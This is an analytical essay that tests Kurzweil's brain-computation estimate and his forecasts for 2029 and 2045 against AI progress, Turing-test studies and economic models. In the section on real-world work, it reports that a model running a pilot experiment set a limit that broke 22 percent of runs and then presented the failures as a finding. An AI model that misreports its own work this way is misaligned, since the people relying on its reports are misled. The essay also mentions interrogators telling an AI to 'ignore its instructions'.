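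Mapping has become cheaper at a similar rate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost per neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. The sharpest fMRI scanners of the early 2020s resolved blocks about 0.4 millimetres wide, compared with one millimetre for the best in Kurzweil's account.

| Measure | Improvement | Doubling time | Gain over 20 years at that rate |
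|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's assumption | | 1 year | 1,000,000-fold |
| Cost of mapping a neuron, 1986–2030 (projected) | 16,000-fold | 3.2 years | 80-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, all methods, past 25 years | 100-fold | 3.8 years | 40-fold |
| fMRI resolution by volume, 2005–2023 | 16-fold | 4.5 years | 20-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, electrodes, 1950s–2011 | | about 7 years | 7-fold |

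If fMRI's resolution had followed Kurzweil's trend from one millimetre in 2005, it would have reached about a hundredth of a millimetre by 2025, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body. Doctors could then have watched individual neurons in a patient's brain.

The figures in the table are rough, and the measures aren't equally important. Counting neurons understates the progress in mapping, since a mouse neuron has far more synapses than a worm's. But the projection for 2030 is optimistic. Wellcome's estimate works out at $100 to $300 per mouse neuron, and that cost would have to fall at least a hundredfold in seven years to meet the projection. Still, none of these measures gives a doubling time close to one year. Kurzweil was right that the tools improve exponentially, but he overestimated the rate by a factor of three or more.

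His forecast of effective brain-based models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s was also wrong. By 2026 neuroscientists had a whole-brain model of a fly that reproduced some of its circuits, and they had mapped a millionth of a human brain. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue, was similarly optimistic and said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ended in 2023 without producing one.

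The reverse-engineering route was therefore decades behind schedule rather than a few years. At a doubling time of three to four years, the millionfold improvement that Kurzweil expected in two decades would take 60 to 80 years. AI may shorten that, as it has already shortened proofreading. Allen and Greaves judged the first two of their three routes better than Kurzweil did, but they were too pessimistic about the third, building AI without a scientific account of the brain. Companies went on to make their most capable systems that way, by training large networks on data.

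## How AI actually advanced, and where the 2029 forecast stands

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models, networks that learn from huge amounts of text by adjusting billions of connection strengths, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. The second stage, reinforcement learning, strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

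None of this requires a scan of a brain. The networks' basic idea, simple units joined by adjustable connections, came from models of neurons in the 1940s. Kurzweil expected brain research to enrich existing techniques, including neural networks, but the enrichment mostly came from elsewhere. An Anthropic researcher with a background in linguistics and neuroscience told the investors' newsletter Air Street Press (*Turning compute into intelligence*) that he brought the habit of doubting his own results to his work, not brain-inspired architecture.

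### Running a program and finding one

Kurzweil's 10^16 cps is the speed needed to run a finished program. It doesn't include the work of producing that program, which neuroscientists and programmers do in his plan. A program that learns from data instead takes a great deal of computing to produce. That computing is measured in total operations rather than speed, because a slower machine can do the same training in more time.

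Training a language model can take far more computation than running it. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (a word or part of one) that it reads or writes. With 405 billion parameters, that is about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If the model holds a four-minute typed conversation and rereads 2,000 tokens of instructions before each of four replies, the computer averages about 2.6 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly one four-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. At that rate, the computer would need more than 40,000 years to perform as many operations as the training took.

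An AI system can hold a short conversation on much less than 10^16 cps, although models that reason at length before answering, or that work in teams, use far more computing than a short chat does. Kurzweil's figure does not cover the computing needed to train such a system. By his estimate, Japan's K computer could have run a mind in 2011, given the right program, but training Llama 3.1 on it would have taken about 115 years.

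### Thirty years at 10^16

Multiplying Kurzweil's brain figure by the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession gives a training total. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^16 cps the total is 9.5 × 10^24 operations, or about 10^25.

The EU's AI Act happens to use the same number, placing extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to pass that threshold by the end of 2028. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

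Anthropic gave its own figure in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took under 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes a further statement that many took "considerably less" and reports that the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. By Kurzweil's brain figure, a typical Claude model of 2026 took less computing than ten human upbringings.

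Ajeya Cotra made this kind of comparison in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Her lifetime anchor multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain estimate based on Carlsmith's work, by about 10^9 seconds to get 10^24 operations. Her evolution anchor estimated the computing needed if AI developers had to repeat the natural selection that shaped the brain a child is born with. She equated this with the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history of animals, roughly 10^25 operations per second for about a billion years (10^16 seconds, rounding down), or 10^41 operations in total.

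| What is counted | Operations |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime to adulthood (Cotra, 2020) | 10^24 |
| Thirty years at Kurzweil's 10^16 cps | 10^25 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Training most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |
| All nervous systems since early animals (Cotra, 2020) | 10^41 |

Her lifetime and evolution anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. She gave the first a weight of only 5 percent and the second 10 percent, and put most of the rest on estimates in between, which she derived from how training computation grows with network size. Whether the brain performs 10^15 or 10^16 calculations per second matters little compared with which process training resembles.

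AI has turned out to need far less computation than the evolution anchor. Training models that prove theorems and write most of a company's code took a total close to the bottom of Cotra's range. In that sense, Kurzweil's figure was a useful guide to the scale of training, though he didn't use it that way.

But the match is less significant than it looks. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over thirty years, and almost any estimate in that range would have matched some well-known model of the past decade. People and models also learn from very different amounts of language. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years takes in about 330 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much text.

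Using more total computation to train a model also does not reliably make it better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The same article describes how much computing companies use on experiments to find a good training method before they commit to a large run. Totals for a single model exclude those experiments, although the experiments are arguably the closest thing in AI to the evolutionary search that produced the brain.

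The most serious difficulty is that the total computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, the requirement drops tenfold in just over fifteen months, so an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 5 × 10^22 in 2026. If training for some human skill takes as much computation as a human lifetime this year, it took far more two years ago and will take far less two years from now, although the brain has not changed.

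Kurzweil said he was not relying on algorithmic gains, but they have since outpaced hardware. A sixfold yearly gain means a doubling in under five months, while the price-performance of AI chips takes 1.7 years to double. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, though he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource.

### The wager with Mitch Kapor

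In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a site that the Long Now Foundation runs for wagers about the distant future. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does. Kapor argued that human understanding depends on bodily experience and emotion, so questioning would expose a machine that had only read about them.

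Turing left most details of his test open, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules that fill them in. A committee with one member for each side of the bet and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews four candidates, the three foils and the computer, by typed message for two hours each, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent a life history. No human participant may use AI to improve their performance.

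The computer has to pass two tests.

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking is demanding. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass only somewhat more than half the time, and so would a real person in its place. A session includes at least three such trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide.

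Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. He or a committee member can call an earlier session by paying for it.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Kurzweil posted his own conversation with the program to show how poor it was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

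#### The 2025 test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then picked the one they believed was human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

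The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In one, they told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. In the other, they asked it to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They had chosen this character in advance because it did best in a trial of several prompts and models. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

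| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a human would score 50 percent. With the character, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than that in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Llama 3.1 scored significantly above 50 percent only with the online participants, and scored 45 percent with the students.

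The result is solid evidence that a machine can pass Turing's test in its usual short form, but it falls well short of the wager's conditions.

| | Jones and Bergen | The wager |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the machine | up to 5 minutes, shared with a person | 2 hours |
| Judges | one student or online participant | three people chosen by a committee |
| Human comparisons | one | three |
| To pass | interrogators pick the machine about as often as the person | two of three judges call it human, and it ranks level with or above two of the three people |

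A typical game had eight messages, and terse answers gave the interrogator little to judge. Goostman's teenage persona had worked in a similar way. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't explain everything, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every comparison. This fairly answers the complaint that their interrogators were gullible, but it doesn't show how convincing the character would be over two hours. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Those who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often. A judge in the wager would have time to try all of these approaches.

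The test's length alone should not be a problem for a current model, since two hours of typing at 40 words a minute comes to about 5,000 words, far less than a model can process at once. A judge is more likely to detect the model because it is too capable. In the study, one of the most reliable signs of a human was a lack of knowledge that any AI would have, so a machine has to hide most of its knowledge throughout the test.

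As far as is publicly known, nobody had held a session under the wager's rules by December 2026 and Kapor had not conceded, so the bet remained open. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). On a related question, their median date for an AI first passing a long test with informed, adversarial judges was April 2029. Those odds look reasonable. GPT-4.5 was already old by late 2026, and the remaining difficulty seems to be more about acting human than about intelligence. That difficulty could still decide the bet, because companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass for a person.

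### What AI could do by late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast is about human-level ability in general, so it also has to be checked against what machines can do outside a conversation.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan put the time horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

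The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

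AI has also gone beyond human experts in some areas, producing results that no test of ordinary human ability would require. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the mathematician's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), the method also settles a more general version, and the two of them wrote the argument in a form that a computer can check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

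The same models fall short at work that many people do every day. Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by its standards for staff. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. One of them, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that in the November round none of six models met the staff standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

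Each piece of work still fails at a score of 82 percent, since somebody has to find and repair the faults. But the best average score rose 17 points between two reports published three weeks apart. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it in a single try.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but test designs and scores for philosophical arguments are hard to check.

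Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the usual charts greatly exaggerate AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own research. He finds that extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 to 41 times too long at an 80 percent success rate. By one of his comparisons, models at OpenAI could reliably handle research tasks of only about twelve minutes. His multiples are rough because they depend on converting a general index of ability into METR's units, and because he had almost no data from Anthropic. The direction of his result agrees with what Epoch and METR found on open-ended work.

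Physical skill, which the forecast also covers, lags too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil still lists robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed among his predictions for 2027.

#### A date that now looks late to some

In 2005, many researchers thought 2029 was absurdly early for human-level AI. By November 2026, several well-known forecasters expected AI to surpass human level before 2029. They were reacting largely to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

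In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward because of it. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Cotra also expects faster progress than she did before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year.

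Erdil is more cautious. In the discussion that Patel hosted, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

In September 2026, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil was still standing by his 2029 forecast (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

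On this evidence, a machine will more likely than not pass the wager's test by the end of 2029. AI is much less certain to match people by then at everything in Kurzweil's fuller description, and the main doubts are about robots and work that calls for judgement.

### Was the method right, or only the date?

The best argument for Kurzweil's method is the fall in the cost of training. In 2005, $1,000 bought about 10^9 cps. Running at full speed for three years, that hardware would do about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations would have needed about $100 billion worth of computers. By 2025, Nvidia H100 chips at $26,000 each could do the same work for under $3 million, on the same assumptions. Real training runs cost more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and also need buildings and power. Even so, within twenty years a start-up could afford what only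 a large government could have paid for in 2005. Kurzweil had insisted that falling prices would make human-level AI possible in the 2020s, while many of his critics focused their arguments on neurons.

This also explains why the route mattered less than they thought. When computing is cheap enough, researchers can use trial and error on a huge scale instead of knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil expected several technologies to compete at any time and progress to come from whichever worked. A defender can reasonably say this happened in AI.

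Kurzweil reached 2029 by a chain of steps, most of which failed. On Epoch's trend, $1,000 of hardware will reach 10^16 calculations per second in the 2030s, and the reverse engineering of the brain is decades behind his schedule. Two developments that his calculation left out made up for the delays. Companies were willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for a single model, which made the $1,000 threshold irrelevant, and algorithms improved several times faster than chips.

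Kurzweil's argument also gave no way to tell how much training a mind would take. In 2005, it could have taken close to the computation of a human lifetime or close to that of all of evolution. At the evolutionary end, 10^41 operations, even his own price curve would have put human-level AI well after 2029. In the 2010s and 2020s, engineers discovered by training larger and larger networks that the requirement was near the low end.

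The second reading therefore fits better. The date may well prove right, but mostly for reasons outside Kurzweil's argument. He deserves credit for seeing that cheap computing would matter more than almost anyone else believed, but much less for the year, which he based on forecasts of fast progress in hardware and neuroscience that were both wrong.

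## How the figure was used to date the Singularity to 2045

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity depends much more directly on the 10^16 estimate than his date for human-level AI does. He reached 2045 in a short passage of chapter 3 by comparing the computing hardware the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains.

### From 10^16 to 10^35

Kurzweil rounds the human population up to ten billion (10^10). At 10^16 cps each, that many brains have a combined capacity of 10^26 cps. He then assumes the world will spend $1 trillion (10^12) a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, and multiplies that billion by the speed $1,000 buys.

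| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for $1,000 (cps) | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Purchases of $1,000 in a year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| New capacity in a year (cps) | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. He assumes that spending on computing stays at $1 trillion throughout, so the billionfold rise in computing power comes entirely from falling prices.

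He also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^29 cps for the year. He thinks $1,000 would probably buy 10^20 cps with special-purpose chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet. The yearly figure equals humanity's total if each brain needs 10^19 cps, his upper bound for neuron-level simulation. But borrowing idle computers can't add to a world total, which already includes them.

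One independent estimate agrees with his 10^35. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who measured the world's computing capacity at seven-year intervals. It grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, then 81-fold by 2000 and another 130-fold by 2007. Extending that acceleration gives about 10^35 cps of new capacity a year by the mid-2040s, although the essay describes it as doubtful that a trend from those years can be extended so far.

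### Different prices for the same years

The book has three versions of the price forecast, and they disagree.

| Part of the book | Speed for $1,000 around 2030 (cps) | When $1,000 buys 10^26 cps |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3, on dating the Singularity | 10^17 | mid-2040s |
| Chapter 3, on personal computers | 10^19 | by 2050 |
| Appendix formula | 10^18.4 | 2049 |

The estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of a hundred, and the lowest is hard to reconcile with the 2045 date. Going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months, whereas the formula's doubling time in that period is about nine months. Starting from 10^20 would require a doubling every eight months, which is much closer to the formula's rate. Kurzweil may therefore have included the special-purpose chips and borrowed computers in his figure for the 2040s, but he doesn't say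 so.

The formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 cps per $1,000 in 2045. At that rate, a trillion dollars buys 2.4 × 10^33 cps, or 24 million times humanity's capacity. To reach a billion times humanity's capacity that year, the world would have to spend about $42 trillion on computers, close to its entire economic output in 2005.

The book is inconsistent about spending too. Chapter 3 puts it at more than $100 billion a year in 2005, rising to $1 trillion by 2030, but the appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives "already about one trillion dollars per year". The appendix may count software and services as well as hardware, though Kurzweil doesn't explain the difference.

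These slips hardly matter on Kurzweil's own curve, which makes up a factor of 42 in less than four years. A forecast forty years ahead can't be expected to be more precise than that. But the formula does show that 2045 is a rounded and rather optimistic reading of his numbers.

### How far the date moves

Changing the figure for one brain changes humanity's total in proportion. The table uses 10^16, the 10^14 that Kurzweil adopted in 2024, and his neuron-level bound of 10^19, with spending fixed at $1 trillion a year. The last two columns start from 10^14 cps for $1,000 in 2024 and assume a constant doubling time. One uses 1.4 years, which is close to the rate in Kurzweil's recent data, and the other uses two years, which is close to the rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit precision.

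| Brain figure (cps) | One year's hardware, compared with all brains | 2005 formula | Doubling every 1.4 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | equal | 2020 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10^14 | a billion times | 2044 | 2071 | 2090 |
| 10^16 | equal | 2026 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 10^16 | a billion times | 2049 | 2080 | 2104 |
| 10^19 | equal | 2034 | 2052 | 2064 |
| 10^19 | a billion times | 2055 | 2094 | 2124 |

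The starting price-performance is uncertain by a factor of a few. In a review of the 2024 book for *The Spectator*, Honigmann gives about 48 billion cps per dollar, half the figure used here, while Kurzweil has quoted half a trillion for a new Nvidia chip. Using the lower figure would delay every date in the last two columns by one or two years, and using the higher one would bring them forward by three to five.

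Raising the brain figure from 10^16 to 10^19 delays the billionfold date by only six years under the 2005 formula. With a constant doubling time, the delay is 14 or 20 years, depending on the rate. At these slower rates, even the lowest brain figure puts the billionfold date at 2071 or later, rather than 2045.

At the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, $1 trillion would have bought about 9 × 10^22 cps at 16 bits, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 cps that the formula implied for that date.

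A defender of 2045 could reply that better algorithms should count as well as hardware. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for recent AI, the combined gain is nearly tenfold a year and reaches a billionfold by about 2036. But algorithms seem unlikely to keep improving that fast for that long, because twelve years at that rate would cut a training run of 10^25 operations to about 5 × 10^15, which $1,000 worth of 2024 hardware could perform in under a minute.

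### Why a billion?

The date depends more on the threshold chosen than on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Under the formula, the hardware produced in a year matches the capacity of all human brains 23 years before it reaches a billion times that capacity. With a constant doubling time, the gap is 42 or 60 years, depending on which doubling time is used.

Kurzweil's only reason for rejecting equality with human intelligence as the threshold is that it does not yet amount to a profound expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive if those of the mid-2040s are. It suggests that a factor of a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* also notes that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a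 trillion.

The factor of a billion may have come from the arithmetic. A year's spending of $1 trillion buys a billion $1,000 computers, so that year's hardware reaches a billion times humanity's capacity exactly when one $1,000 computer equals all of humanity. Kurzweil uses that milestone elsewhere in the book, but it has no special connection with how much human life changes.

Kurzweil has also not kept to one threshold. Earlier in chapter 3, he describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", which would take until 2055 by the formula. In his summary of the 2024 book, he says that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, which keeps the date but lowers the factor by six orders of magnitude.

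#### The 2024 version

Kurzweil expects the millionfold expansion to come from connecting brains to computers. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, people will be able to link their brains directly with AI by 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* adds that he expects the connection to have a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. A Cato Institute review says the result would be people with millions of times more computing power than biology gives them.

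The forecast therefore now requires less hardware. Ten billion people at 10^14 cps each, enhanced a millionfold, need 10^30 cps, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^35 in the 2005 book. In 2023, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10^14 cps. If that amount doubles every sixteen months, as in Kurzweil's data, $1 trillion would not buy 10^30 cps until about 2053. To buy it in 2045, the world would have to spend about $80 trillion that year.

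A few early users would need far less, and Kurzweil doesn't say that everyone will be connected by then. The difficulty for early users is the link itself, which depends on surgery or something like his nanobots. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that the 2024 book still emphasises price-performance but avoids numerical forecasts, so readers can't check its 2045 date against a curve as they could in 2005.

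### A year's production against a standing total

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares a stock with a flow. The 10^26 cps for humanity is the capacity of all the brains that exist at one time, while the 10^35 cps is the capacity of the computers made in one year. He should have used the capacity of all working computers.

Counting the total stock of computers instead of one year's production would make little difference, and it would help Kurzweil's case. When new hardware improves quickly, the latest year's production makes up most of the total. If spending is constant and no computer is ever scrapped, the total is about 1.6 times a year's production at the formula's rate for 2045, which would make his date six months earlier. At one doubling every two years, the total is 3.4 times a year's production, which would make the date three and a half years earlier.

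### Does machine capacity count for more?

Kurzweil argues that machines would be more powerful than people even with equal computing capacity, because machines can share skills and memories and remember accurately. He adds that they always work at peak capacity, while humanity uses its 10^26 calculations per second poorly.

Sharing skills is the best of these reasons. Every person has to learn arithmetic separately, but a company can train a language model once and run any number of copies. This advantage is limited because copies of one model all know the same things, so a million of them add less variety than a million people with different experience.

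The claim about peak capacity is much weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's reliance on idle internet computers to bring forward his date for cheap hardware. If machines waste 99 percent of their capacity, that capacity must double seven more times for them to do the same useful work as fully used machines.

AI Impacts makes the simpler objection that a machine can be better than people in some ways without being better overall. A program that remembers perfectly, for example, may still lack judgement. The calculation treats every cps as equally useful, whether it comes from a brain or a chip, and whatever program the chip is running.

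### What more computing is worth

A billion times the computing capacity need not mean a billion times the intelligence, or an economy that grows much faster. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, saw two possible outcomes if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate of Moore's law.

Computers might go on doing mostly the same things, very fast and at almost no cost. Computing would then add less and less to economic growth, because making something cheaper hardly matters once it is nearly free. The rest of the economy would carry on as before, with services such as haircuts taking as long as they do now.

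Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had already done with photography and music. Each activity would then improve as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example is communications. He says productivity there grew by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then, from around 1990, by about 70 percent a year for anything that could be sent in digital form. If much of the economy followed, even a few years of such growth would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

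Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same. As prices fall, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Steady growth of around 3 percent a year requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He thought the actual value was slightly above one.

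Quiggin also pointed to weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power. If every doubling extended forecasts by two hours, for example, a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings, would extend them by only 60 hours. If most valuable problems are like this, Kurzweil's exponential growth in capacity will produce steady progress rather than a sudden break.

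When Quiggin posted the review again in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, a reader named JW Mason tested it with US government data. From 2001 to 2011, the current value of all the country's computers had risen by only 3 percent, while the official measure of their quantity, which adjusts for quality, had risen by 133 percent. Americans had much more computing power, but it was worth about the same in dollars. Mason took this as settling the matter against a singularity.

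That conclusion was hasty, because a decade of spending on office and home computers is weak evidence about machines that can do a person's job. If a program can replace a lawyer, the demand for computing includes the demand for legal work. In 2005, Quiggin himself did not rule out the Singularity, and he thought even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for.

Quiggin republished the review twice more in late 2026. The subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about forecasts that never come true, although twenty years from then is 2046, only a year after Kurzweil's date. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the argument to the AI boom. The price of using AI is falling fast and demand is rising just as clearly, but he doubts that demand will rise enough to repay what companies have spent on data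 centres. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but adds that nobody can be sure.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's record of computing costs showed two jumps rather than smooth acceleration. He also turned Kurzweil's idea into an economic model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He put the brain's capacity at about 10^18 calculations per second, but his model does not use the number. The model's results depend on whether computers can replace other inputs, especially labour.

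In the model, output comes from labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. Output then grows as follows:

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

K is the amount of information capital, A is its productivity, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. If businesses can easily replace labour with computers, α rises towards one as computers improve. The economy then consists of machines whose output pays for more and better machines, and its growth rate rises without limit. If businesses can't easily replace labour, α falls towards zero and the economy's growth slows to the rate at which the workforce grows, however good computers become.

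Nordhaus ran the model with a fixed workforce, capital whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 (a value above one means computers replace labour easily). Growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages were rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers received a shrinking share of income. Chips improve several times faster than 10 percent a year, but most of an economy's capital isn't chips.

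He then looked for signs of this in US data, mostly up to 2014. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now uses five data series to track three of his six signs and adds seven series of its own. The table gives the lab's assessment of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an economic singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
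|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | unclear | not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but a century or so from the threshold | strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no | not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | yes, but over a century from the threshold | mild to strong evidence |
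| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | no | not tracked |

Nordhaus also tested something close to Quiggin's elasticity, using 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slows growth by about 0.1 percent a year. The share spent on newer information services did rise as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

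Two of the Stanford lab's 12 indicators show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence, and six are neutral. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before modern AI. Output growth was still around its historical average. The lab reasonably concludes that there is no decisive evidence so far. A technology affects national statistics only after it has spread through many businesses, so normal growth in 2026 is weak evidence about 2045.

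Explosive growth is also possible in theory without Nordhaus's assumption that labour is easily replaced. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, data lets machines do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. Data or machines alone produce only finite growth, but together they can make output unbounded in finite time. The result does not show that any real economy is near such growth.

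#### Kurzweil's answer about GDP

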